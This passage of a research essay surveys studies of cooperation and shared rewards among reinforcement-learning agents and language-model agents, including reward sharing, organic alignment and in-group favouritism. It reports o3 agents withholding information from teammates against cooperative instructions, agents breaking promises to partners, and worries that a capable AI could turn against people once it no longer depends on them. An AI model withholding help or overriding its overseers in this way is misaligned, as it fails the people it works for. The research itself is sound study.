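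Unlike goodwill, which changes how much Ana values each outcome, team reasoning changes whose decision she thinks it is. The philosopher Hein Duijf claimed to have proved that team reasoning can nevertheless be viewed as a change in payoffs. Colman (2022) replies in *Team reasoning cannot be viewed as a payoff transformation* that altered payoffs can mimic any theory that predicts what people will choose. For example, suppose Ana gets an imaginary bonus of 2 whenever she chooses Hi. She will then choose Hi whatever Ben does, as a team reasoner would, but the bonus doesn't explain why she chooses it. The bonus also makes little sense if the original payoffs already included everything she cared about.

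Team reasoning faces a similar objection. If the only sign that Ana thought as a team member is that she chose Hi, then "team reasoning" may just be a new name for her choice. There is also a simpler explanation, which psychologists call level-n reasoning. Someone who expects Ben to pick at random picks Hi, because it gives her 1 on average and Lo gives her 0.5. Someone who expects Ben to reason this way also picks Hi. *Testing team reasoning* acknowledges that level-n reasoning explains the result too.

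Better evidence would show separately that people who think of themselves as a group coordinate more. *Testing team reasoning* reports that group identification is related to coordination in pure coordination games, where every way of matching has the same payoff. Level-n reasoning is less useful there, since a player who expects the other to choose at random has no reason to prefer any option. But this relationship doesn't show that identifying with the group changed how people reasoned, because people who think alike may both match more often and feel more like a group.

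Team reasoning doesn't remove doubts about the other person either. In Bacharach's version, a team member follows the plan that is best for the group, given the chance that others won't follow it. Suppose that in the original stag hunt, Ana and Ben each think as a team member with probability ω and otherwise hunt hare. The pair's expected total is 8ω² + 6(1 − ω) if team members hunt the stag and 6 if they hunt hare. Hunting the stag is therefore the better plan only if ω is above 3/4, the same threshold as before, though Ana's doubt is now about whether Ben sees them as a team rather than whether he will come.

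Two agents with the same payoff can agree that they should both keep to the same side and still not know whether to choose left or right.

### Learning from a common reward

Computer scientists can give artificial agents exactly the same payoff. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn reward. *Towards More Effective Multi-agent Coordination via Alignment* (Ma, 2022) describes the standard arrangement for teams, in which all the agents receive one reward that depends on the state of their shared environment. By the argument above, adding concern for teammates to this reward would change nothing, but the agents still have to learn what to do.

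Agents with the same payoff may be unable to tell whose action helped. Suppose two packing robots each try a new method on the same day. One method adds 2 to the team's reward and the other takes away 3. The reward falls by 1, so both robots drop their new methods, even though one method was an improvement. Researchers call working out who contributed what *credit assignment*.

Agents that share a payoff have more trouble telling whether their own actions helped as the team grows. If each of a robot's 100 teammates is also experimenting, and each experiment randomly raises or lowers the shared payoff by 1, their combined effect typically varies by about 10 from one day to the next. A robot whose own change adds 1 would need hundreds of days to notice, so it lacks the information to pursue the goal it shares with its team.

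The agents also learn at the same time. One robot may learn to leave the heavy boxes because the other takes them, while the other is learning to leave them too. Ma points out that, from a single agent's point of view, the environment keeps changing, which makes learning unstable. A common solution is to use information from all the agents during training and let each act on its own afterwards. That becomes difficult with many agents, and it isn't possible when an agent's partner is a person or a robot somebody else trained.

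*ELIGN* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested agents in a task where three agents had to occupy three targets. In one version, all three started at the centre, equally far from every target, so the layout didn't indicate who should go where. Agents that could see the whole area did almost as well as usual, occupying an average of 0.45 targets at any moment instead of 0.46. Agents with a limited view fell from 0.46 to 0.26, but they may simply have had trouble finding the targets, which were at the edge of the area in this version. The even layout itself seems to have been only a small obstacle for agents that had trained together.

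One reason may be that teams can develop different conventions during training. One team might learn that its first member takes the northernmost target and the others follow clockwise, while another team learns to go anticlockwise. Both teams would do well on their own, but if someone swapped a member of one into the other, two agents could head for the same target even though they have the same payoff. Ma and colleagues gave agents an extra reward for doing what their teammates would predict, and report that this helped them coordinate with partners from separate training runs.

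### Language models with a shared goal

Language models already know many human conventions and can talk to one another, which might help them avoid these problems. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* with teams of ten copies of the same model. Each agent had tasks that required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. An agent could ask for a piece or send one without penalty, and the sender kept its own copy. The researchers instructed every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

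Each agent earned revenue only from the tasks it submitted, so it gained nothing when a teammate succeeded. The agents shared a goal only because their instructions gave them one. But helping cost an agent nothing, so an agent that gave any positive weight to a teammate's success should have helped.

To find out what went wrong, Yadav and colleagues ran versions in which the system automatically either sent or answered every request. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of what a simple cooperative program achieved.

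| Model | Agents did both | Requests automatic | Answers automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Copies of OpenAI's o3 could do the work when they received the information they needed, but they often failed to send it to each other. In 39% of its private reasoning notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it to bargain, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did so in theirs. Such notes may not reveal why a model acts as it does, but o3's notes fit its behaviour.

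Yadav and colleagues also conclude that o3-mini withheld information, but this is less convincing. When copies of o3-mini wrote their own requests to one another, they answered 95% of the requests. Their performance collapsed only when the system sent requests on their behalf, so the volume of requests may have overwhelmed them.

A $1,000 bonus for each piece sent, a tenth of the value of a task, nearly tripled o3's output, to about 49% of the cooperative program's. Explicit instructions to ask for what it needed, send what others asked for, and submit when ready raised its output by 83% without changing anyone's payoff. The bonus may have worked through self-interest, or it may have made clearer that sharing was part of the job. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

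Agents that try to work together can still fail. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks. Each agent added a different feature to the same software in its own workspace, and the pair succeeded only if the combined code passed the tests for both features. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent adding both features.

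The agents could message each other, and spent up to a fifth of their steps doing so. Messaging reduced the number of clashing edits but didn't significantly increase success. The agents would agree on who edited which lines and then build features that didn't work together. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had heard its partner's plan but acted as if the partner wouldn't carry it out. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised, and in the remaining 26% the agents didn't communicate properly, for instance by leaving a direct question unanswered.

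In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four. That is a steeper fall than would be expected if every agent had to get its own part right and each failed independently. If each had an 83% chance of getting its part right, pairs would succeed 69% of the time and groups of four 47%.

Newer models do better, at least with a partner who behaves well. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) scored 18 models only on tasks that each could solve alone. The five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 96–98% of these tasks when nothing went wrong in the team. When a scripted teammate caused a problem, such as holding back a crucial fact, scores fell by 20 to 47 points across the 18 models. In negotiations where a teammate on the same side pressed for its own preferred split, the flagship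 models reached the best deal for the team only 14% of the time.

Coordination is harder still when agents work for different people and nobody has given them a common goal. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of requests that called for conflicting changes to the same code, though a single solution could satisfy both. Claude Opus 4.8 found such a solution 62% of the time when one agent saw both requests, but only 16% of the time when two agents worked in parallel without knowing about each other. Letting the two agents exchange messages closed only a small part of the gap.

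*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) found that many agents in larger groups did nothing. When agents for different researchers shared a computing budget, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. This isn't free-riding, because an agent that does nothing also fails its own user.

In another of their tests, four agents each had a software change to finish before a deadline, but there wasn't enough time to test all four changes. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 81% of the value of the best possible plan, compared with 92% for one agent acting for everybody. The researchers then told every agent which changes had priority and added a leader who dropped the least important one, and the teams reached 97%. Opus 5 agents did about as well without the leader as long as they all knew the order, because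 each agent could then work out when to go ahead and when to wait.

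## Learning agents trained on shared and separate rewards

Artificial agents are well suited to testing whether shared incentives can make an agent care about a partner it didn't care about before, because a designer can link two agents' payoffs exactly and cut the link at any time. Several research groups have trained agents that help each other, but in each case we need to ask how much of the agents' care for each other the researchers built in directly.

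Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, taking actions more often when they have earned reward. Training adjusts the agent's *policy*, the rule that turns its observations into choices. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Once training stops, the policy runs without reward, so an agent can keep doing what used to earn reward after the designer has changed the rules.

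### Writing regard into the reward

Suppose two such agents play the donation game, and neither can respond to what the other did before. If each learns from its own points, both learn to keep. The designer can instead train each agent on

(1 − w) × its own points + w × its partner's points.

Giving takes 1 from the agent's points and adds 3 to its partner's. If the agent's reward puts weight w on its partner's points and 1 − w on its own, giving changes that reward by 3w − (1 − w), or 4w − 1. Training therefore favours giving when w is above 1/4. At exactly 1/4, the agent gets the same reward whether or not it gives. In general, if giving takes c points from the agent and adds b to its partner's, the threshold is c/(b + c).

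Dividing the formula by 1 − w doesn't change which action is best, and turns it into

own points + w/(1 − w) × partner's points.

This is a utility function with a fixed regard weight of w/(1 − w). When w is 1/4, the regard weight is 1/3, the same threshold as before. When w is 1/2, the weight is 1, and both agents learn from the same reward. So the partner's points matter to each agent because the designer shared the rewards, not because of anything the agents learned. The agents still have to learn how to help, which can be difficult.

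Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, calculate the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while still doing best by cooperating, whatever the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma with the same costs and benefits as the running example, each agent can keep 3/4 and must give away 1/4. In their versions of the stag hunt and of chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way, each agent can keep 2/3.

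Agents in larger groups have to share more of their reward. If a gift still adds 3 in total, split equally among the other agents, each of n agents can keep at most 3/(n + 2) of its reward, which is 3/5 in a group of three and 1/4 in a group of ten. At that limit, the regard weight on each other agent is 1/3 whatever the group's size. Agents in a larger group share more because they have more agents to care about, and they don't need to care more about any one of them.

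Agents can keep more of their reward if they share only with the agents that affect them. Willis and colleagues give an example with three agents in a circle, where each can help only the next one. Each can keep three quarters of its reward if it passes the remaining quarter to the agent that helps it.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) defines the same threshold for games with many steps, where actions change the situation the agents face next. In any of these games, if each of n agents keeps 1/n of its reward and shares the rest equally among the others, they all receive the same amount. This is the common reward described in the previous section, and it has the same coordination problems.

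### A contract between selfish agents

Willis and colleagues propose a binding contract that selfish agents would sign because it pays. They don't intend the agents to care about each other. Suppose Ana promises Ben 40% of whatever she earns in the donation game, where giving costs a player 1 and the other player receives 3. If Ben gives, he loses 1 and gets 1.2 back from Ana, so he gives. Ana doesn't give and ends up with 1.8, whereas without the promise she would have had nothing. If they both promise slightly more than a quarter of their earnings, they both give, and each ends up with 2.

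In this example, the promise gives Ben a stake in Ana's earnings without changing his feelings. But a program trained under the contract would receive the same rewards as one whose designer had added its partner's points to its own. Its training would be identical whether we called it a selfish agent with a stake or a caring agent with a regard weight, and only the removal test could distinguish the two.

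Some methods let agents decide for themselves how to share. Willis and colleagues describe one by Ian Gemp and colleagues, in which agents learn during training whose losses to share. The algorithm adjusts the sharing weights to improve the group's worst stable outcome, so although the weights are learned, concern for the group's welfare is built into the algorithm from the start.

### Earlier attempts

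In 2018 Edward Hughes and colleagues built a more complicated preference into their agents, a dislike of inequality adapted from Fehr and Schmidt's model. As Willis and colleagues explain, an agent that earns less than average receives an extra penalty. If one agent profits by behaving selfishly, the others fall below the average, and the penalty trains them to punish that agent if they have a way to. The agents learned to punish during training, but the researchers had built in the dislike of being behind that made punishing worthwhile.

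In 2020, Kevin McKee and colleagues compared populations in which every agent was given the same degree of concern for others with populations in which the degree varied. They found some evidence that payoffs were more equal in the varied populations. This finding is about the effects of a mixture of preferences that the researchers chose.

### Seeing hunger and sharing it

Noticing that its partner is in trouble might be enough to make an agent help. Yoshida and Man (2025) tested this in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* with a simulation based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food, and its partner can only wait. At each step the possessor either eats or passes food across. Each agent's energy is high or low, and an agent that isn't fed drops from high to low with probability 0.1 per step.

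The possessor's reward is the fall in its hunger. Yoshida and Man score hunger at about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. They compared four versions of the possessor. The first knew only its own hunger and was rewarded only for reducing it. The second could also observe the partner's energy. The third couldn't, but its reward also counted the partner's hunger, at half the weight of its own. The fourth could observe the partner's energy and also had the shared reward.

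The possessor that could only observe its partner's energy rarely passed food, and kept the partner alive no better than the one that was neither coupled nor able to observe it. Coupled possessors passed food often. The coupled possessor that couldn't see its partner's energy fed it too much, to be safe, while the one that could see it learned to pass food when the partner was hungry.

The partner can't repay anything, so the possessor isn't helping in the hope of a return. But the reward formula determines the result in advance, as Yoshida and Man partly acknowledge when they point out that a possessor concerned only with its own hunger does best to eat every time. Passing food to a hungry partner gives the possessor a 10% risk of becoming hungry, which adds 0.29 to its expected hunger, and lowers the partner's by 2.9. If we consider only the next step, passing is worthwhile whenever the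 possessor's reward gives the partner's hunger a weight above 0.1. Yoshida and Man set the weight at 0.5.

The run also ended for both agents if either stayed hungry for ten steps. This didn't help the partner, because the possessor earned reward by becoming less hungry, and one that was already full earned nothing by surviving longer. A shared ending gives an agent a reason to help its partner only if the agent would lose reward when the run ends.

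The more interesting experiment examines how an agent could work out its partner's hunger. Yoshida and Man gave both agents an "emotional expression", five numbers that depended on hunger in the same way for each. The possessor learned to infer its own hunger from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to the partner's. The table shows the average number of steps the pair lasted in a larger environment, where the possessor had to carry the food across a row of squares. Paired figures are for two ways of presenting the partner's expression.

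| Possessor | Decoder trained | Decoder untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Observes only | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| Coupled only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Observes and coupled | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

The averages for coupled agents are uncertain by about 370 to 800 steps either way. Even so, coupled agents clearly kept the pair going longer, and those with both abilities did much better with a trained decoder. An untrained decoder also helped, though it should have been useless, and Yoshida and Man say they don't fully understand why.

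So the possessor learned to recognize its partner's state, and the researchers gave it the reason to act on that information. Understanding someone's hunger is equally useful for feeding them or starving them.

### A fair learner with a selfish partner

In the studies so far, the researchers fixed what each agent learned from. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* instead simulates selection between two ways of learning. Each player has a strategy that depends on the last round, and occasionally considers a small change to it. A selfish learner makes the change if it raises its own payoff. The other kind, which I'll call a fair learner, tries to raise the pair's total payoff when the two players earn similar amounts, and to close the gap when they don't.

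In a repeated donation game where cooperating takes 1 from a player's payoff and adds 2 to its partner's, two selfish learners ended up cooperating in about 6% of runs, and most of the rest ended in mutual refusal. When one player was a fair learner, most runs ended in cooperation. If both players begin by refusing, their payoffs are equal, so the fair learner tries to raise their total payoff and starts to cooperate occasionally, at a small loss to itself. Once its cooperation depends on what its partner does, the partner can earn more by cooperating too.

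The fair learner also helped pairs take turns. In one game, each player averaged 1 if both cooperated in every round and 1.25 if they alternated. Two selfish learners ended up with 1 in over 99% of runs, while a pair with one fair learner reached 1.25 in over 99%. Stag hunts were harder, and even two fair learners sometimes got stuck hunting hare.

By the end of a successful run, the selfish learner may be cooperating in every round, because cooperating with a fair player has increased its own payoff. Its objective is still to maximise only that payoff.

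Players' objectives change only when they can switch between the selfish and fair learning rules, according to how well each has done. Selfish learning then becomes less common in many games, as long as players switch rules much more slowly than they adjust their strategies. If they switch about as quickly, selfish learning wins, presumably because a fair learner needs time to change how a selfish partner plays. This is again selection of preferences, except that players learn their strategies instead of playing best replies. Selection can favour concern for the pair's total, but the researchers had to include that concern as an option.

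### Cooperation and dominance without a reward

Agents can also act without being given a task. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that maximise *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions could affect its own future. A robot in the middle of a room has more empowerment than one wedged in a corner, because it can end up in more places. At each moment, the agents calculate which action would leave them with the most influence, instead of learning by trial and error. They treat what other agents do as noise.

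In the simplest case, a tendon connected two pendulums, so neither could move without pulling on the other. The two agents cooperated when they had similar strength, but when one was stronger, it dominated. The same motive split a flock of 125 agents into two bands heading in opposite directions.

Helping and dominating both emerged without anyone programming them into these agents, but they emerged only as behaviour. Each agent acted to increase its own influence throughout, and the pendulums were joined by the same kind of connection whether the agents ended up cooperating or one dominated the other. Shah and colleagues also define an altruistic agent, which maximises another agent's empowerment, but the designer chooses which agent it helps.

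### Organic alignment

Softmax, an AI research company, hopes to get further than this. Its head, Emmett Shear, who co-founded Twitch and was once interim chief executive of OpenAI, calls its approach *organic alignment*. According to Softmax's *Align to flourish*, individuals align in this way when they depend on one another in a group and take on the group's flourishing as a shared goal. Its main example is the body, where liver cells and muscle cells do different daily work but share the goal of keeping the organism healthy.

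Softmax contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI system follows a set of rules or somebody's orders. That works until the rules or orders are wrong, and the smarter the system is, the more often it will be right when they are wrong. The company plans to train small groups of agents to align with each other in simple games, combine these groups into larger agents, and repeat the process until the agents can align with people.

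The claim is about what agents want as well as what they do. The summary of the Complex Systems podcast episode *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear* describes AI systems that develop "genuine care for their local communities". *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares*, from a16z, describes teaching AI systems to care about people as people naturally do. In October 2026, Shear and David Bloomin followed these interviews with an essay, *Origins of Trust*. According to Softmax's *Writing*, the essay is about two theories of where trust in AI systems comes from.

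The body is a doubtful model for this. Nearly all of its cells carry the same genes, and most can pass them on only if the whole body reproduces, so their interests coincided before any of them specialised. Selection also acted on an enormous number of bodies and eliminated those whose cells didn't cooperate. Cells show that selection can produce parts that serve a whole, but not that agents with separate interests will come to care about each other by working together.

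The arrangement sometimes fails even in bodies. Shear has said on Twitter that failures of organic alignment look like cancer, while failures of hierarchical alignment look like coups, and that a body needs an immune system in addition to well-behaved cells. But an immune system protects a group only if defenders can usually beat attackers, and a very capable AI system that turned against its group might be impossible to stop.

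Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark* measures teamwork. In its first game, agents gather resources and defend a colony, communicating only through movement and a few symbols. The benchmark puts agents into random teams to measure which ones raise their teammates' scores. But each team is scored collectively, so a high score is evidence of skill at teamwork but not of goodwill.

Softmax's *Train, eval, test, repeat* invites people to enter coding agents in ranked leagues, where one entrant can rise only by passing another. Softmax says that later games will require agents to develop shared goals and values, which would be more relevant to whether shared incentives make agents care about one another. Neither description reports an experiment in which agents kept helping their teammates after the shared score was removed.

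On the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, a commenter on *Alignment first intelligence later* raised two objections. The first is that organic alignment among people sometimes produces a Stalin or a Mao. Such people may never have shared the group's goals and only acted as if they did until they no longer needed its approval, though we usually say that power corrupted them. The second is that AI systems aligned with a greater whole might come to see humans as parasites on it.

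Both objections are about what happens when one side stops needing the other. Under the stake rule, a selfish AI system that depends on people has reason to treat them well, but that reason weakens as it learns to manage without them. The pendulums are a toy version of the same worry, since the agents cooperated only while neither was much stronger than the other. Organic alignment would answer these objections only if the agents had come to care about people for people's own sake by the time they no longer need them. Softmax has offered an analogy for how this could happen but has not yet demonstrated it.

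### Sympathy as an innate reward

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, doubts that interdependence alone can make agents care about one another. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) and later essays, he argues that much of the human brain learns from scratch during a person's life, using rewards supplied by older parts such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Some of these innate rewards concern other people. When Ana sees Ben burn his hand, she feels a trace of pain herself, and circuits that evolution gave her make that feeling unpleasant.

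On this view, children become kind because their brains find other people's joy and approval rewarding and a loving family provides both, not just because kindness benefits them. An agent without those rewards could grow up in the same family and learn which acts of kindness get it what it wants. It might behave very well and still drop the kindness whenever something else worked better.

Yoshida and Man's result fits this argument, since observing a partner's need had no effect until that need counted toward the agent's own reward. But their agents were tiny, so nobody would have expected them to develop sympathy on their own.

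Byrnes also suggests that the same machinery can make an enemy's pain pleasant. If he is right, shared incentives could matter a great deal for people without creating sympathy from nothing. Ana might come to see Ben as a friend under team pay or as an enemy in a tournament, and circuits she already had would produce the sympathy or the pleasure at his pain. Gioia's teammates could then have felt real goodwill after five minutes of counting coins together, but we would still have no reason to expect it from a program that learned only from its own points.

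One reply is that interdependence among people's ancestors may have helped produce these circuits. I think the disagreement is smaller than it seems.

Evolution changed rewards over many generations, whereas ordinary training changes only an agent's policy. To repeat what evolution did, a designer would have to let the reward functions vary and keep the ones that did well. Softmax says organic alignment needs a learning process as powerful as evolution or culture, which might mean one that selects reward functions in this way.

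One weakness in Byrnes's argument is that an agent trained on a reward doesn't necessarily end up pursuing that reward. Suppose an agent plays a thousand different games, earning only its own points, and does better in each when its partner does well. It could learn a separate habit for each game, or it could learn one general rule, to help its partner prosper, and apply it in a new game where helping earns nothing. The general rule might win because it is simpler, as a regard weight sometimes did in DiGiovanni and colleagues' simulations. But the agent might equally learn to help whoever is currently useful, which is just as general and earns more.

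### An experiment that could decide

To find out which rule an agent has learned, one could train two groups of agents on the same large set of games. The first group would learn from shared rewards. The second would learn only from their own points, in games where a partner's success brings them points later. The second group matters more, because the designer has already built regard for the partner into the first group's rewards. A third group, for comparison, would earn a reward for each helpful action.

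The experimenter would then end the link between the agents' rewards and make sure that partners couldn't repay any help. The agents would need new ways to help, because an agent with a fixed policy would keep helping in the old ways even after the link ended. For example, an agent that had only ever carried food to its partner might be shown what a gate does, then be able to give up some of its own energy to open it for the partner. Carrying food would no longer benefit the partner. An agent that values its partner's payoff should switch to opening the gate, and do so more readily when the partner gains more, while an agent acting from habit should keep carrying food.

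Another useful test would be to replace the partner with a fuel gauge that rises and falls in the same way. If the agent works just as hard to fill the gauge, it has learned to keep a number high, whether or not that number describes a partner.

An experimenter can tell a person that team pay is over, but a simple learning agent can't detect that rewards are no longer shared unless its training included some games with shared rewards and some without. That training will already have taught it to stop helping when rewards are separate. Without such training, an agent that helps after the change may be acting as if rewards were still shared. Language models make this problem easier to avoid, because the experimenter can explain the new rules to them in words.

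In the last stage, training continues, but every agent learns only from its own points. In the donation game with w at 1/2, each gift used to raise the giver's reward by 1 and now lowers it by 1, so training discourages giving as strongly as it once encouraged it. Byrnes's argument implies that all three groups will stop helping, because nothing rewards it anymore. If organic alignment works as Softmax hopes, the second group should keep finding new ways to help long after the third group has stopped.

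If agents kept helping others to their own disadvantage through a long period of training against it, that would be hard to explain without something like care. If the helping died out, the result would be less informative. The agents might never have cared, or they might have cared until training removed it, as selection would in time remove the generosity of Akçay's monkeys. The speed of the decline and the agents' behaviour at the gate before the new training began would help distinguish these possibilities.

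## Favouritism among language-model agents

Unlike agents that learn only from rewards, which start with no information about one another, language models have been trained on text about teams, rivals and loyalty before they are given a partner. A researcher can also put them in a group just by telling them that they belong to it. In minimal-group experiments, people favour others who share an arbitrary label. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested whether language models do the same and, if so, whether the label is the reason.

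### Eight agents and two labels

Each of Chen's basic societies had eight copies of one model, split into two groups of four with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group (an insider) and a member of the other group (an outsider). Each agent's log recorded what that agent had given and received, and which group everyone belonged to. Each agent then made several one-off choices, some with the log and some without, and some with the group labels hidden.

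In the costless version of the task, the agent had to give all ten points away. In the costly version, it could keep as many as it liked. Chen measured favouritism as the insider's points minus the outsider's. The label effect is the favouritism an agent shows when it sees the labels but has no log, and the history effect is the additional favouritism it shows when it also has the log. Chen tested eighteen models, fifteen from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, and the table shows both effects for six of them.

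| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | History effect, costless | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 1.27 | 5.29 | 7.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

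When GPT-4.1-mini could not keep points for itself, the label alone led it to split them about 8 to 2. When it could keep points, most of that effect disappeared and the log mattered more. Twelve of the OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points when they could not keep any, and in all twelve the effect fell by 2 to 7 points when they could. When models could keep points, the history effect reached about 3.5 to 8 points on eleven of them. The history effect extended to newcomers who had the insiders' label but had never dealt with the agent.

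As far as Chen could find, all earlier studies of group labels in language models used choices in which the model gave up nothing. The wording of such tasks seems to prompt models to act out favouritism. GPT-4.1-mini gave all ten points to the member of its own group in more than half of its choices. That share fell to 25% when Chen deleted a sentence telling the model that it would receive nothing either way, and to zero when the model could keep points for itself.

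Some of the difference between the two versions is arithmetic, because an agent that keeps six of its ten points can't favour anyone by more than four. On most models, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points without a log and at most 2.8 with one. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, gave away a little over two points without the log and all ten with it. When it couldn't keep any points, it gave insiders about 98% of them based on the label alone. If it divided its gifts the same way when it could keep points, the log made it much more generous but hardly any more biased towards insiders.

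### What the agents had watched

Better evidence that history affects partiality comes from logs that Chen wrote. In one, each group favoured itself. In another, everyone split the points evenly, and in a third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. A fourth log matched the first, except that one insider had been stingy to the agent and one outsider generous. The agent then divided points between those two. The table gives favouritism in the costly version with the labels hidden, and a negative number means the outsider got more.

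| Model | Groups favoured themselves | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured outsiders | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

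All eighteen models favoured outsiders after seeing their own group do so, which would be strange if belonging to a group had made the agents fond of its members. Chen concludes that the agents were conforming to what they had seen.

Agents may favour insiders partly to repay them, since insiders give an agent more than outsiders do when each group favours itself. Many agents do seem to respond to how individuals have treated them. In the fourth log, eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider than to the stingy insider, while the four smallest still favoured the insider.

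GPT-6 Astra had seemed indifferent to groups in the societies that produced their own logs, where it split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. But its agents all opened with even splits, so they never saw anyone favour a group. When Chen's script showed them groups that favoured their own members, they favoured their own group too. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved in much the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards outsiders but hardly copied favouritism towards insiders.

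Many agents still favoured insiders when Chen hid the labels. When Chen also gave the two candidates new names, so that the agent could no longer find them in its log, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. The agents had therefore been recognising individuals rather than showing a lasting attachment to the group. When the labels were visible, changing the names made little difference.

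In another experiment, Chen wrote continuations in which agents moved to a different group. When the agents then divided points between two strangers, 14 of the 15 models favoured the stranger with the new group's label over the one with the old group's. Some models, including o3 and GPT-6 Astra, kept giving to former companions who had been good to them, while GPT-5.6 Terra and the GPT-4 models favoured the new group instead. Some models' regard for particular individuals can therefore outlast shared membership, at least while they can still see the log of past kindness.

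The size of these effects depends on how the task is worded. When Chen rewrote the task in plain prose, GPT-4.1-mini's history effect fell from 3.77 to −0.10. In nine stronger models, the effect stayed above 2 under all four wordings. The paper is a single-author preprint, and most of its comparisons use only four to eight societies per model.

Members of a group shared no payoff in this study, so when one Blue agent gained a point, the other Blue agents got nothing. Chen's results therefore show that favouritism can arise without shared incentives, but Chen did not test what shared incentives would add. The agents were not wholly independent, since they received points from one another during the ten rounds, as Tajfel's participants did.

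### Agents with a team goal

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) had six copies of a small model play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with the textbook payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, and varied the agents' goals between tournaments. In one tournament, they told each agent to get the highest personal score. In another, the agents formed two teams of three, aimed for the highest team score, and played only against the other team. In a third, the agents had both goals and played against everyone.

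In the first round of each match, agents had no information about their opponent's identity or team. Qwen3 cooperated in 27% of these rounds with the personal goal, 26% with the team goal, and 39% with both. The figures for Phi-4 were 29%, 29% and 43%. The third model, Cogito, cooperated most with the team goal alone, but it also understood the game least.

Tonini and Galke see this as evidence that rivalry between groups and repeated meetings together make agents more cooperative towards strangers. But in the third tournament, two of an agent's five possible opponents were its own teammates. Cooperating with a teammate raises the team's total by 1 if the teammate cooperates too and by 3 if it doesn't, while cooperating with a member of the other team lowers it by 2 or 1. Counting only the current round, an agent trying to maximise its team's points should cooperate with an unknown player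 who is less than 43% likely to cooperate. Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated at about that rate or just below it, so the agents could have been following their instructions without any goodwill towards strangers.

In *The Energy Society* (Hansen and Tonini, 2026), agents used up energy whenever they generated text and gained it by doing jobs or receiving donations. An agent that ran out of energy shut down. Agents with a cooperative objective donated energy to restart others, and sometimes shut down themselves as a result. Agents with a competitive objective rarely sabotaged others directly, but they showed subtler signs of self-interest.

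An agent that shuts down to save another gives up its own material payoff. But if its instructions made the group's success its objective, it may only have been pursuing that objective, as a chess program does when it sacrifices a queen. We would learn more by observing how it treated the same companions after its objective was replaced.

### The last round of a market game

One market experiment comes close to testing what happens when the reason to cooperate ends. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, used Google's Gemini Pro to play two firms that sell the same product for ten rounds. If the firms produce x₁ and x₂, the first earns

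π₁ = x₁(15 − x₁ − x₂),

and the second earns the same with x₁ and x₂ swapped. Two selfish firms that play once each produce 5 and earn 25. If both produce 3.75, they earn about 28 each.

Yao and colleagues worked out the regard weight that would make each choice the firm's best one. A firm that maximises π₁ + α₁π₂ stops increasing its output when

15 − 2x₁ − x₂ − α₁x₂ = 0, so α₁ = (15 − 2x₁ − x₂)/x₂.

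Both agents began by producing 5, which implies a weight of zero. One cut its output to 4 and then to 3.75, and the other followed. By the fifth round both were producing 3.75, which implies a weight of 1.

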